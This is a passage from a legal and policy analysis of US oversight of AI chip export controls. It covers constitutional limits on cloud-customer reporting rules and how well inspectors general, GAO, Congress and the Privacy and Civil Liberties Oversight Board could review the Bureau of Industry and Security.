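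The encryption argument works best when only the customer holds the key, an option the big providers offer. By default, though, the provider often manages the keys, so it could decrypt the files itself. Since *Chatrie*, customers may not need this argument, because the majority's comparison with stored documents didn't depend on the documents being locked.

*Carpenter* and *Chatrie* may not help most customers who train large models, because those customers are companies. Both cases are about people's private lives, and the Court has long given companies less privacy than individuals. Gorsuch's approach would suit companies better because he would ask whether the data belonged to the customer, and a company has a good claim to own a model it paid to train.

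The Fourth Amendment restricts only the government and those acting for it, so it also matters why a provider looks at a file. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they know of them, but doesn't require companies to look for them. Several appeals courts have therefore held that companies scanning for the images act for themselves. In one case, Facebook only had to state that it had its own business purpose.

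Lu concludes that the cloud customer rule would not turn providers into government agents, because it would require them to report training runs they knew about but not to search for others. A law requiring providers to inspect customers' training data probably would, since there is no public sign that the large providers already do this.

This reading of the proposed rule is a little generous. Allison and Triolo point out that providers know their customers' names and can see heavy use, but would need new procedures to learn how a customer trained a model, tested its safety or suffered a security breach. Providers would mostly have to ask the customer. A questionnaire isn't a search of the customer's files, but the answers aren't ordinary business records either. Miller gave his bank checks because he wanted to pay people. A company would describe its security breaches to a cloud provider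 only because the government made the provider ask, so the disclosure is harder to call voluntary.

A provider can also become a government agent without receiving an order. In 1989 the Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug tests that federal rules allowed railroads to run but did not require, because the government had made clear that it wanted the tests and their results. The Court still upheld the tests as reasonable. If Commerce limited the cloud rule's proposed exemption for cooperative providers to those that scanned customers' files, courts could well treat the scans as government searches.

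Appeals courts disagree on whether investigators need a warrant to look at a file that a private company's software has flagged but no employee has opened. Two have required one, and two have not. If a provider's software flagged the Boston start-up's training run as suspicious, whether the government could see the scans without a warrant might depend on which court heard the case.

### Reports that call for an opinion

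The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Courts are lenient about duties to disclose plain commercial facts, as long as the facts are uncontroversial and the burden is reasonable. Lu expects reports of names, dates and chip-hours to pass this test. But the proposed rule also required providers to identify models that could help with malicious hacking. A provider that can't see inside an encrypted model would have to give an opinion about it, and the government would need a stronger justification to compel that opinion.

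A 2024 ruling supports this distinction. The federal appeals court for the western states blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought the law compelled companies to give opinions on contested subjects. Commerce could avoid most of this problem by asking companies for measurable facts and judging the danger itself.

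Lu also argues that the government would violate the First Amendment by making a provider write software to defeat its own encryption, because code can express ideas and the provider would be breaking its public promises of privacy. This argument is the weakest part of the article. The best-known decision treating code as speech, which the court later withdrew, concerned an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. A decryption tool on a provider's servers has no comparable audience. Since 1994, federal law has also required phone companies to build networks that the police can tap.

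The courts nearly decided the issue in 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI found another way in first. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) treat the question as open in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, an analysis published by the legal website Lawfare, whereas Lu thinks a broad decryption order would probably fail.

Bernabei and colleagues discuss software built into chips to check that developers are training what they say they are. They would let it collect snapshots of model weights, but not training data. Lu would instead prefer chips that report only how much computing took place and where. A snapshot copies what is often the developer's most valuable asset, and it looks more like a stored document than a bill. After *Chatrie*, Lu's narrower approach is legally safer.

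Bernabei and colleagues think the main obstacle is political, and they are encouraged by AI companies' willingness to share safety information with the government. That willingness is less useful when the information belongs to cloud customers. Many customers never read their provider's terms of service, and courts disagree about whether accepting those terms counts as consent to searches.

### Customers abroad

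*United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990) concerned American agents' warrantless search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not apply because he had no significant voluntary connection with the United States and the property was abroad.

A company in Jakarta may keep its files in Virginia, so officials would be searching in the United States. The Supreme Court has not decided such a case. In a 2016 case about Section 702 surveillance, the appeals court for the western states held that the foreign target's location mattered, not where the government collected his messages. Renting a server probably wouldn't create enough of a connection to the United States to change that. Foreigners living in the United States and the American subsidiaries of foreign companies are much better protected.

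The Wuhan laboratory on the cloud company's client list therefore has no realistic constitutional claim, even if it learns of the report. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights either.

An American provider keeps its own rights when its customer is foreign, but it generally can't assert the customer's rights. In 2017 a federal judge in Seattle dismissed Microsoft's attempt to raise its users' Fourth Amendment rights against secret government demands. Foreign customers therefore depend on the provider having its own reason to object, such as cost or lost business.

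Allison and Triolo suggest that developers report to their own governments, which would share selected information with one another. American cloud companies would only confirm that the developer had reported. This would reduce the problem for customers in allied countries, who would then have whatever rights their own country's law provides. It would do little for companies in China, because they may not want to report to Beijing and Beijing may not want to share the information.

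### Which demands need a neutral reviewer

| What the government wants | Does the Constitution require a neutral reviewer? |
|---|---|
| Names, payment details and total use, under a published reporting rule | Probably not |
| Continuous, detailed usage logs | Possibly, for American customers |
| A provider's business records, on demand | Yes, if the provider objects, unless courts treat it as closely regulated |
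| An American customer's code, data or model weights | Normally a judge, except in an emergency |
| The same files from a foreign customer abroad | Probably not |
| A provider's opinion of what a model can do | Review would not cure the problem, which is compelled speech |

Where the Constitution requires a judge's approval, getting it once at the start may not be enough. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, wrote in *Chatrie* that the warrant gave the police too much freedom to choose which users to investigate further. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and narrowed the list only because Google insisted. A court that approved a cloud reporting program could avoid this problem by setting the criteria for opening a customer's files, or by requiring officials to return to court before opening them.

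Elsewhere, Congress decides whether to require outside approval, and it has often required more protection than the Constitution does. Two years after *Miller*, it gave bank customers the right in many cases to be notified and to object before federal officials obtain their records. But it exempted reports that banks must file by law, so the change did little for people named in suspicious activity reports.

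The Stored Communications Act of 1986 may be a bigger obstacle to cloud reporting than the Fourth Amendment. It generally bars companies that sell computer storage or processing to the public from giving the government customer records without legal process. Investigators can get names and payment details with a subpoena, but they usually need a court order for more detailed records. An appeals court held in 2011 that the act also protects foreign citizens' emails on American servers. Commerce would have to show that a reporting rule under IEEPA fits within the act, or ask Congress for an exception. Congress could make outside review a condition of that exception.

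## Can inspectors general, the GAO and Congress do the job?

The Commerce inspector general, GAO and congressional committees can already see nearly everything the Bureau holds, including the customer lists. But none of them has a standing duty to check how the Bureau treats the people on those lists, and their main audits from 2024 to 2026 were about enforcement, staffing and computer security. They could do much of an overseer's job if Congress ordered a regular review and paid for the staff, but they still could not stop a bad decision unless Congress passed a law.

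| | Inspector general | GAO | Committees of Congress |
|---|---|---|---|
| What starts the work | Its own choice, a request or a law | Usually a request from Congress or a law | The chair's choice |
| Access to the Bureau's files | Yes | Yes, with exceptions for some intelligence and White House records | Yes, if the chair or senior minority member asks |
| Power to stop a license or listing | No | No | Only by passing a law |
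| Who can remove its head | The President, after telling Congress why | Congress, for stated reasons | The chamber's majority |

### What each can and cannot do

The Inspector General Act of 1978 lets the Commerce inspector general (IG) audit or investigate the Bureau without anyone's permission, and the Secretary of Commerce can't forbid it. The IG can read the Bureau's records and subpoena documents from companies, but can't normally force people outside the government to testify. The office must keep the Secretary and Congress informed of its findings. It may not run the programs it audits, so it can't approve a license or take a company off the Entity List. The Bureau can refuse its recommendations.

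The Bureau is also a small part of the IG's work. The *Office of Audit and Evaluation FY 2026 Work Plan* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, puts the department's annual budget at around $11 billion. The same auditors cover the Census Bureau and the agency that runs the weather service.

GAO usually starts work when someone in Congress asks. Its 2024 study of the chip rules began with a request from senators, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. GAO can follow a decision across departments, which would help with the remote access rule, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it. But GAO has had trouble getting records from the White House. In 2002 it sued Vice President Dick Cheney for the names of people his energy task force had met, and a federal judge dismissed the case.

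GAO also issues legal opinions, including one about the Bureau. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), issued in May, considered the Bureau's 2025 announcement that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The law firm Pillsbury reads the decision as separating ordinary discretion over enforcement from a blanket policy that in effect suspends a rule, and concluded that the AI Diffusion Rule was still legally in force. The Bureau did not rescind most of it until six months later. Exporters had a clearer view of the law in the meantime, but GAO couldn't make the Bureau act.

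In Congress, the main committees for export controls are Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs. Under ECRA, the President must notify both before changing the EAR and explain why, but doesn't need their consent. The committees can hold hearings, subpoena witnesses and propose changes to the law. Since a 1983 Supreme Court decision, though, Congress can overrule the executive branch only by passing a measure that the President can veto.

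Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) describes bills that would let Congress block chip sales, including the AI OVERWATCH Act and one that Elizabeth Warren and Jim Banks were planning in February. These bills have a serious weakness, because Congress has long had a similar procedure for arms exports and has never managed to block a sale with it. Advance notice of sales might still be worth having, because a department may drop a sale it doesn't want to defend in public.

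### Who may see the license files

ECRA's confidentiality rule, 50 U.S.C. § 4820(h), keeps license files from the public. It covers applications, decisions, investigations and anything a company submits under a reporting requirement, including the lists of remote users and the recurring reports on exempt chips. The Bureau must refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for this material unless the Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

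The rule benefits the laboratory in Wuhan because its competitors can't find out from the Bureau how much computing power it rents. But the laboratory can't use an information request to find out what the file contains about it either.

Congress has much better access. The U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section requires the Bureau to give a committee with jurisdiction any information obtained under the EAR that its chair or ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) requests. This is an unusually strong right for the minority party, which normally has to rely on an agency's goodwill. The committee may not disclose confidential submissions unless the full committee decides that withholding them is contrary to the national interest. GAO staff may pass such information only to Congress.

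The cloud customer rule rests on IEEPA and would sit outside the EAR, so neither ECRA's secrecy rules nor the ranking member's right of access would automatically apply to its reports. Commerce would probably have to rely on the general exemption for confidential business information to keep the reports private, and Congress would have to write new access rights into law.

Warren and Gregory Meeks, the ranking Democrats on the two committees, tested the right of access in December 2025. They asked to receive by 12 January 2026 the applications, approvals, conditions and supporting evidence on H200 sales to China, according to *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (Office of Rep. Gregory Meeks, 2025). They also asked for a briefing before the Bureau approved any license.

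Warren and Meeks said in the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren, Meeks Statement on Trump Administration's Approval of Advanced AI Chip Sales* that Commerce sent information on the first approval nearly two months late. Nvidia had made the approval public on 25 February. Warren and Meeks said the file left them "more concerned than ever", but the law barred them from publishing the details. Voters therefore could not tell whether the license was dangerous or the two Democrats were exaggerating.

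It isn't clear what a ranking member could do if Commerce refused. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit let House Democrats sue under a different law that gives small groups of members a right to documents. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their case, so whether members can sue is unsettled again.

Warren used the right again in July 2026. She asked for records by 7 August on whether the Bureau's handling of the AI Diffusion Rule had let foreign factories make advanced chips for Chinese front companies, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). A month earlier, she and Senator Andy Kim had called on Lutnick to testify about chips reaching the overseas units of Chinese firms, according to the South China Morning Post's *Senators blast Trump for allowing AI chips to be sent*.

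Even the routine reporting has been unreliable. ECRA requires Commerce to report to Congress by 31 December each year on the fiscal year just ended, so the 2024 report was due while President Biden was still in office. In spring 2026, neither that report nor the 2025 one was public, according to Transport Topics. By late July the 2025 report had appeared, but Warren was still asking for the 2024 one in a letter posted by the Senate Banking Committee.

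Even a complete set of reports would not cover how the Bureau handles customer data. The U.S. Code requires the reports to cover topics including processing times, enforcement, the effects on American technology, and approved licenses for restricted parties. It doesn't require them to state how many customers the Bureau holds information about, who has searched that information, or how many mistakes the Bureau has corrected.

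The remote access rule came out about six weeks before this Congress ends, so most of the scrutiny will fall to the next one. Democrats take control of the Senate in January 2027 and will then be able to call hearings and issue subpoenas there, which a ranking member generally can't do alone. A Senate Banking majority could also vote to release details of the H200 licenses if it decided that secrecy was against the national interest, but it would first need to remove the names of customers who have done nothing wrong.

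### What the auditors examined

The IG's two most detailed recent audits of the Bureau examined end-use checks, in which American officials visit a foreign buyer to see whether it is legitimate or whether goods are where they should be. An officer rates each check favorable, unfavorable or unverified. "Unverified" can mean that the buyer refused to cooperate, or that the officer couldn't find the buyer or get into the building.

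The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) examined how well the Bureau detected illegal shipments to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023. Auditors reviewed 157 of 676 checks and interviewed the eight specialists who chose them. The Bureau's case system was missing supporting documents for 111 of the 157, and staff could not find any documents for seven of those. The Bureau had not opened an investigative lead for seven of the 38 buyers rated unfavorable.

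The specialists were also supposed to put every unverified buyer on an internal watch list, which triggers closer review of future license applications. Of 94 such cases, they left 15 off the list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked, and one addition took 706 days.

The Bureau already knew about some of these problems because the IG had found in 2020 that specialists used different methods to choose which shipments to check and left some checks open for years. The Bureau wrote new guides in response, but they covered data entry and didn't explain how to identify risky shipments.

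The auditors made six recommendations and the Bureau accepted four. It refused to do a cost study of automation, saying that work was already under way, and the IG did not pursue the matter. It also refused to assess how many high-risk shipments it should check. Under Secretary Kessler argued that a target number would encourage rushed inspections, and the Bureau pointed out that it had only 11 export control officers and one analyst posted abroad. The IG thought this did not address the recommendation and asked the Bureau to reconsider, which is about the most an inspector general can do.

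The second audit, published in June as the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026), covered checks made after goods had reached China and Hong Kong. The Bureau approved 642 of these over five fiscal years, or roughly one for every 14,600 exports. That ratio understates the coverage, since many exports are farm goods and other items that don't need inspection. More worrying, 99 of the 642 were still open long after they should have been closed, which managers learned from the auditors. Staff had never carried out 23 of them, and half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.

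The Bureau objected to the finding that its enforcement was inadequate, but accepted both recommendations, to track the checks properly and to report on them to the head of enforcement. It also asked the IG to black out sensitive details. The public version gives the value of the 23 unchecked shipments, $1,750,091, but not their contents. An overseer of customer reporting would face the same problem, and it would be better if someone other than the Bureau made the final decision on what to remove.

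Other reviews covered different ground:

- In December 2024, GAO reported on how the Bureau wrote and enforced its chip rules. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the 11-month audit found that the Bureau had dealt with problems companies had in complying.
- In June 2025, the IG reported on simulated cyberattacks that its staff had carried out against the Bureau. They wrote that the Bureau "could not detect our attacks" until they set off alerts on purpose, as MeriTalk reported, and its response then failed to shut them out. The test led to 13 recommendations, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog*.
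- Later that month, GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) examined staffing and license reviews. The Bureau's funded positions had grown from 403 to 585 since 2013, but it had not made a bureau-wide workforce plan since 2016. Officials in other departments said it had sometimes removed license conditions they had agreed on without asking them. The Bureau said those conditions were redundant or inconsistent with its standard terms.

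Commerce agreed with all four of GAO's 2025 recommendations, but they remain open, and the department has said it won't respond further. The Bureau has also ignored other recommendations that it rejected.

None of these reviews was designed to assess whether the Bureau collected too much information about customers, shared it too widely or treated anyone unfairly. The cyberattack test comes closest, because a hacker who got in might reach the customer files. Better records would also help a company that the Bureau had rated wrongly. But the auditors criticized the Bureau for adding too few companies to the watch list too slowly, and did not report on whether any had been listed by mistake.

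The law tells inspectors general to promote efficiency and prevent fraud and abuse, so their work emphasizes those goals. Congress has tended to raise similar concerns. Inside Trade's *Senate panel report* describes an investigation in which a Senate subcommittee's majority staff concluded that the Bureau had not used all its enforcement powers and that Congress had given it too little money.

Audits like these can lead the Bureau to demand more information. Parisa Salehi, a former inspector general of the Export-Import Bank, the government's export lender, expects the China audit to bring closer scrutiny of exporters. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) advises companies to improve their due diligence and paperwork. These checks may well catch more smugglers, but they also mean more questions for customers, whom nobody is assigned to represent.

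### Who is the inspector general?

Commerce has not had a Senate-confirmed inspector general since January 2024. Peggy Gustafson resigned that month after a House committee found that she had exposed a whistleblower's identity, according to *Removed Acting Commerce IG Returns in Wake of Trump's IG Purge*, by POGO, a nonprofit that monitors the government. Her deputy, Roderick Anderson, took over, but the committee's leaders from both parties asked President Biden to replace him with an outsider. Biden chose Jill Baisinger, from the Interior Department's inspector general's office.

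In the first week of his second term, President Trump fired nearly 20 permanent and acting inspectors general, including Baisinger. The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for removing an inspector general, and he did not do so. It was less clear whether the requirement protected Baisinger, who was only an acting inspector general.

Eight of the others sued. In September 2025, Ana Reyes, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that their dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate them, reasoning that Trump could give the notice and lawfully fire them again a month later. Under the ruling, the notice is legally required, but it gives little protection to an inspector general deciding whether to open an awkward investigation. Whether Congress could protect these officials more strongly depends on the limits of the President's removal power, which the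 Supreme Court took up in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Anderson returned briefly after Baisinger's dismissal. In June 2025 Trump notified Congress that he would replace Anderson with Duane Townsend, a career investigator in the same office, according to Government Executive's *2 independent watchdogs quietly replaced by Trump* (2025). In a similar notice about the Education Department, Trump said he was informing Congress as a courtesy and denied that it could limit his power to remove any officer.

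Duane Townsend has now passed the legal time limit on acting service. GAO's *Violation of the Time Limit Imposed by the Federal Vacancies Reform Act*, a letter to the President dated 17 September 2026, found that he had broken the law by signing a December 2025 report as acting inspector general. Nobody now uses that title, and the office's page on Townsend describes him as "Performing the Duties of Inspector General". The Congressional Research Service explains that an agency can often delegate a vacant post's duties in this way, although some courts have rejected delegations that look like acting service under another name.

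Commerce does not seem close to getting a permanent inspector general. By November, the White House had sent the Senate six nominations for inspector general, none of them for Commerce, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Six Watchdogs Get Walked Through the Senate Before the Landlord Changes* (2026).

The office has kept working, and its audits of May and June 2026 were blunt, but they are weaker evidence of independence than they seem. Both began under Biden and dealt almost entirely with checks from his time in office or earlier, and Kessler replied to one by promising to fix "the last administration's weaknesses". An audit of the H20 payments or of Nvidia's contacts with the Megaspeed investigators would be a much harder test of independence. Agents who suspect interference will also hesitate to approach the office because it exposed a source in the whistleblower case.

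GAO's head, the Comptroller General, has better protection because the term is 15 years and the President can't fire the holder. But the President chooses the nominee from a list that congressional leaders can suggest names for, and the post is changing hands. In November 2026 the Senate's homeland security committee scheduled a hearing on Eric Ueland's nomination, according to its *Nominations* (2026) page. Ueland has held a senior post in the White House budget office, whose decisions GAO often examines.

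### What a regular review would add

Giving the work to existing bodies has large practical advantages. The IG's auditors have already used the Bureau's case system and interviewed its specialists, and the office has staff who can handle classified files. Congress wouldn't have to create an agency, find members for it or fight over its powers in court. If lawmakers wanted the customer lists examined in 2027, this would be the fastest way to do it.

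At present, though, audits are slow. The Russia audit took about two and a half years from start to publication, and the China audit nearly two. A customer whose details the Bureau recorded wrongly in January 2026 would have lost access to computing power long before such an audit appeared. The customer can write to the IG's hotline, but the office doesn't have to investigate or reply.

Congress could fix part of this by requiring an annual review with a deadline and a few dedicated auditors. The auditors would check a sample of files to see whether the Bureau asked for more than its rules allow, how long it kept names, who searched for them and which other agencies received them. ECRA lets the Bureau share licensing information case by case even with agencies that have no role in enforcement, so a log of those transfers would be especially useful.

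The workload looks manageable. The Bureau expected its January 2026 rule to produce about 100 more license applications a year. At two working days each, one auditor could read them all in 200 working days. The remote access rule will add more, but auditors could read only a sample.

The audit of the FBI's national security letters is a good precedent. The FBI uses these letters to demand customer records from phone companies, banks and internet providers without a judge's approval. The Justice Department's inspector general already had the power to audit their use, but in 2006 Congress required it. A year later the IG reported that 22 percent of the 77 case files examined contained possible violations that the FBI had not identified. Agents had also obtained phone records with more than 700 letters claiming emergencies, some of which did not exist. The FBI stopped using these emergency letters.

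A 2001 law also requires the same department's inspector general to take complaints about civil rights abuses by department employees and report on them to Congress twice a year. Congress could give the Commerce IG a similar duty toward customers, including foreign ones. This would help most if the IG could tell a customer that the Bureau had corrected an error, without revealing the rest of the file.

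Even a duty written into law may not be carried out, as the missing 2024 annual report shows. The President could also remove an inspector general who carried it out too zealously. Congress could reduce that risk by having GAO do the review every second or third year, since the President can't dismiss GAO's head and its auditors can also examine files at the Treasury and other departments. Either reviewer would publish its findings and leave the decision to the Bureau.

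## Could the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board take this on?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB) reviews counterterrorism programs for their effect on privacy and liberty. It can't oversee the Bureau today, because its governing law limits its work to terrorism and it has only one of the three members it needs to act. If Congress rewrote the law and the President and Senate filled the seats, the board would be fairly well suited to overseeing customer reporting but poorly suited to overseeing chip licensing.

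Congress created the board in 2004 on the recommendation of the 9/11 Commission and placed it in the Executive Office of the President. In May 2007 one member, Lanny Davis, resigned and accused the White House of trying to control the content of a board report. That August, Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency within the executive branch.

### What the board can do

Section 2000ee of Title 42 of the U.S. Code gives the board a full-time chairman and four other members, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms for six-year terms. No more than three members may belong to the same party, but three are enough for a quorum, so a President could have a working board with members from only one party.

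The board advises on proposed laws, rules and policies. When an agency wants to keep or expand a power, the board considers whether the agency has balanced its need for the power against privacy and liberty, and has adequate supervision and guidelines for using it. The board also reviews existing programs, including how agencies share information.

The advisory job would be useful at the Bureau, which issued both of its 2026 chip rules without asking for public comment first. Board members with security clearances could have read the drafts in confidence and raised privacy problems before the rules took effect.

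The board may see relevant records, including classified ones, from any part of the executive branch, and may interview officials. Unlike Commerce's inspector general, it could question the Treasury and the National Security Council about the remote access rule. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board complains to the agency's head, who must provide access. The law sets out no next step if the agency's head also refuses. Since 2015, the board has had no legal right to information about covert actions.

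The board is weaker when it needs evidence from companies, because it can't issue a subpoena. A majority of its members must ask the Attorney General, who has 30 days to issue one or explain why not. The Attorney General must then tell the judiciary committees of any refusal. If the board wanted to know what a cloud provider had voluntarily given federal investigators, the Attorney General would decide whether to make the provider answer, even though the Justice Department might have received the data.

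The board reports to Congress and the President at least twice a year and publishes as much as secrecy laws allow. Its reports must list any proposal that the government carried out against the board's advice. The board can't block a rule, correct a file or decide a complaint.

### The words Congress would have to change

The sections on the board's purpose and functions refer to protecting the nation from terrorism seven times. A few of the Bureau's decisions might be related to terrorism. The Arrow listing involved Iranian-backed groups, for instance, and the board could probably review how the Bureau shared a customer list with counterterrorism investigators. But a Chinese laboratory that rents chips to train a language model has nothing to do with terrorism, and the cloud customer rule is mainly about hackers.

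Presidents have sometimes invited the board to do more. Executive Order 14086, issued in 2022 on signals intelligence, asked the board to review its new safeguards for foreigners. MLex's *PCLOB staff finds US implemented proper intelligence policies* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the board's staff found that the intelligence agencies had properly implemented the order, which underpins an agreement on data transfers from Europe.

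A President could ask for a similar review of the Bureau's customer files without waiting for Congress. However, the board's legal right to records covers only what it needs for its duties under § 2000ee. Commerce could refuse a request outside those duties, and a later President could withdraw the invitation. A lasting role would need changes like these:

| Subject | What § 2000ee provides now | What Congress could write |
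|---|---|---|
| Programs covered | Efforts to protect the nation from terrorism | Add export controls and reports on computing customers |
| Interests protected | Privacy and civil liberties | Add the accuracy and confidentiality of business information, including foreign companies' |
| Evidence from companies | The Attorney General decides on subpoenas | Let the board issue its own, with a court to enforce them |
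| Members' expertise | Civil liberties, privacy and relevant experience | Require at least one member who knows export controls or computing |
| Committees that receive reports | Names those on the judiciary, homeland security, oversight and intelligence | Add Senate Banking and House Foreign Affairs |
| Dismissal | No rule | State the permitted reasons, if the Constitution allows a limit |

Only the first change is needed to bring the Bureau within the board's remit, but the second matters more to the laboratory in Wuhan. A company's name on a list of cloud clients is not obviously a matter of privacy or civil liberties. The present law doesn't restrict the board to protecting Americans, but a 2016 Senate intelligence bill would have confined its work to the privacy and liberties of US persons. If Congress wants foreign customers covered, it would be safer to say so in the law.

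Congress should also state in ECRA that the board may read license files, so that the Bureau cannot cite the law's confidentiality rule to withhold them.

### What its reports changed

The board did its best-known work soon after it began operating. President Obama nominated its chairman, David Medine, in December 2011. The Senate confirmed him 53 to 45 almost a year and a half later, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Under the law at the time, only the chairman could hire staff, so the board could do little until Medine arrived in May 2013.

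A few weeks later, Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. The board had only a handful of staff, but it published its report on the program on 23 January 2014, about seven months after the leak. It found, by three votes to two, that the law the government relied on did not authorize the program, and recommended ending it.

The board also tested the government's claims that the program worked. It found no case in which the program had directly helped disrupt a terrorist attack, and only one in which it had arguably helped identify an unknown suspect. The board could check these claims because its members and staff could read classified files and question the agencies. A similar review of the Bureau could establish how often a list of remote users had changed a licensing decision.

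Congress ended the bulk program in June 2015. The same law let outside advisers appear before the surveillance court, and the board had recommended something similar. The board wasn't the only influence on Congress. Snowden's leaks had caused a public outcry, a presidential review group had also called for changes, and an appeals court had ruled the program unlawful a month earlier.

In its first report on Section 702, published in July 2014, the board found the core of the program lawful but recommended that NSA analysts explain in writing why they expected a particular foreigner's messages to produce useful intelligence. The NSA changed its procedures to require this. The safeguard is modest, but it applies to foreigners abroad, who had no realistic way to demand it themselves. The Bureau could adopt an equivalent by requiring officials to record a reason before they search for a cloud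 customer's name.

In February 2016 the board reported that agencies had at least partly carried out all 22 recommendations from the two reports, or had taken significant steps toward doing so. The board was judging compliance with its own advice, so it may have overstated their progress. Even so, the agencies responded better than the Bureau did to GAO in 2025, when Commerce accepted four recommendations and then left them open.

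Other reports came too late or changed less. In February 2020 the board found that the smaller phone-records program that replaced the bulk one had cost about $100 million over four years and had twice produced information the FBI didn't already have. By then the NSA had shut the program down. The board began reviewing surveillance under Executive Order 12333, which governs much of what intelligence agencies do abroad, in 2014 and didn't release its public report until 2021.

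The board split along party lines when it returned to Section 702 in September 2023. Tucker reported that its three Democratic members recommended new limits on the use of Americans' messages, including a requirement for court approval, despite the Biden administration's warnings that this could slow urgent investigations. The two Republicans disagreed. In April 2024, after a debate that included the board's findings, the House rejected a warrant requirement on a tied vote of 212 to 212.

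This record suggests that the board does best when it asks factual questions that nobody outside the agencies can answer, such as whether a program has caught anyone. Reviews of customer reporting would involve many such questions. The board would probably split much as Congress does on a question that divides the parties, such as whether to sell H200s to China.

### One member left

In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the board's three Democrats: Sharon Bradford Franklin, the chair; Edward Felten, a computer scientist; and Travis LeBlanc, a lawyer. One of the board's five seats was already vacant, so the only remaining member was Beth Williams, a Republican who had worked in the Justice Department during Trump's first term.

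The board still publishes reports. In October 2024, while it had a quorum, it adopted rules for operating without one. Staff may continue projects that the board has already opened and, with the remaining member's approval, publish reports and make recommendations, as Williams explained in 2025.

The arrangement preserves some of the board's work, but it would do little for the Bureau. The board isn't known to have opened any project on chip licensing or cloud reporting before January 2025, and Williams doesn't have the votes to open one now. The board also needs a majority of its members to request a subpoena. If Congress extended the board's remit now, the board would lack the quorum to start the new work.

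There are also doubts about how independent a board with one member can be. On 2 April 2026 the board released a staff report, PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which lists Williams as the only member. The report supported the program's value, including searches for information about Americans. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, described the report as a strong case for renewal. Senator Ron Wyden said no one should "fall for it", according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026).

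Williams had opposed the Democrats' main proposals in 2023, so the report could reflect Williams's own views rather than White House instructions. But readers in 2023 could compare a majority report with a dissent, and by 2026 no other member was left to write one. If a single member cleared the Bureau of misusing customer data, the affected companies might reasonably doubt that finding, however careful the staff had been.

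The board may soon have no members. Williams was the only member in late May 2026, and no one seems to have been appointed since. Her term ended on 29 January 2026, and the law lets a member stay for up to one more year. Unless Trump reappoints her or chooses someone else, and the Senate agrees, the last seat will be empty by the end of January 2027. The October 2024 rules allow staff to publish only while one member remains, so staff reports would stop too.

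Vacancies have been a problem for most of the board's history. It had no quorum from its relaunch in January 2008 until August 2012, and again for long periods after 2017. By a rough count, it has been able to act as a board for only about half the time since the relaunch.

### The dismissed members' lawsuit

Felten and LeBlanc sued in February 2025. To show that their dismissals were unlawful, they must establish both that Congress protected board members from dismissal and that the Constitution lets Congress do so.

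The law has no provision on whether the President may dismiss members at will or only for cause. Its history supports the dismissed members' case. Under the 2004 law, members served at the President's pleasure, but Congress removed those words in 2007, when it made the board independent.

On 21 May 2025, Judge Reggie Walton of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled for Felten and LeBlanc in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's page on the case, Walton held that Congress had validly created an independent body whose members had implied protection from removal, and he ordered the board to treat both men as members.

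The appeals court suspended that order on 1 July. The D.C. Circuit's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025) relied mainly on the fact that the board's statute doesn't expressly limit the President's power to dismiss its members. Three judges said Congress must use very clear language to impose such a limit. The Supreme Court has occasionally inferred one when a law was silent, but only for officials who decide cases. The board only studies programs and gives advice.

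The judges were predicting who would win, so their order didn't settle the appeal. On 18 July the full court declined to rehear the matter, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025). In October the court put the appeal on hold pending the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025).

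After the Supreme Court ruled in *Slaughter*, a different three-judge panel heard the appeal on 17 November 2026 (D.C. Circuit, *Recordings*; Birle, 2026, *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*). The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December.

*Slaughter* concerns what Congress may do, so the panel could rule for the government without applying it, by agreeing that the 2007 law never protected the members from removal. Congress could then pass an explicit protection, and the courts would have to decide whether it was constitutional. The board's lack of power hurts the members on the statutory question, because judges are less willing to infer protection for a body that decides no cases. It helped them on the constitutional question, at least before *Slaughter*, because the Supreme Court had left some room for Congress to protect members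 of expert bodies that did not exercise much executive power, and few federal boards exercise less than this one.

Even a complete victory would not restore the quorum. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, so he could return. But Felten's term had already ended, and the extra year the law allowed him ran out in January 2026. The board would have only LeBlanc and, until the end of January, Williams.

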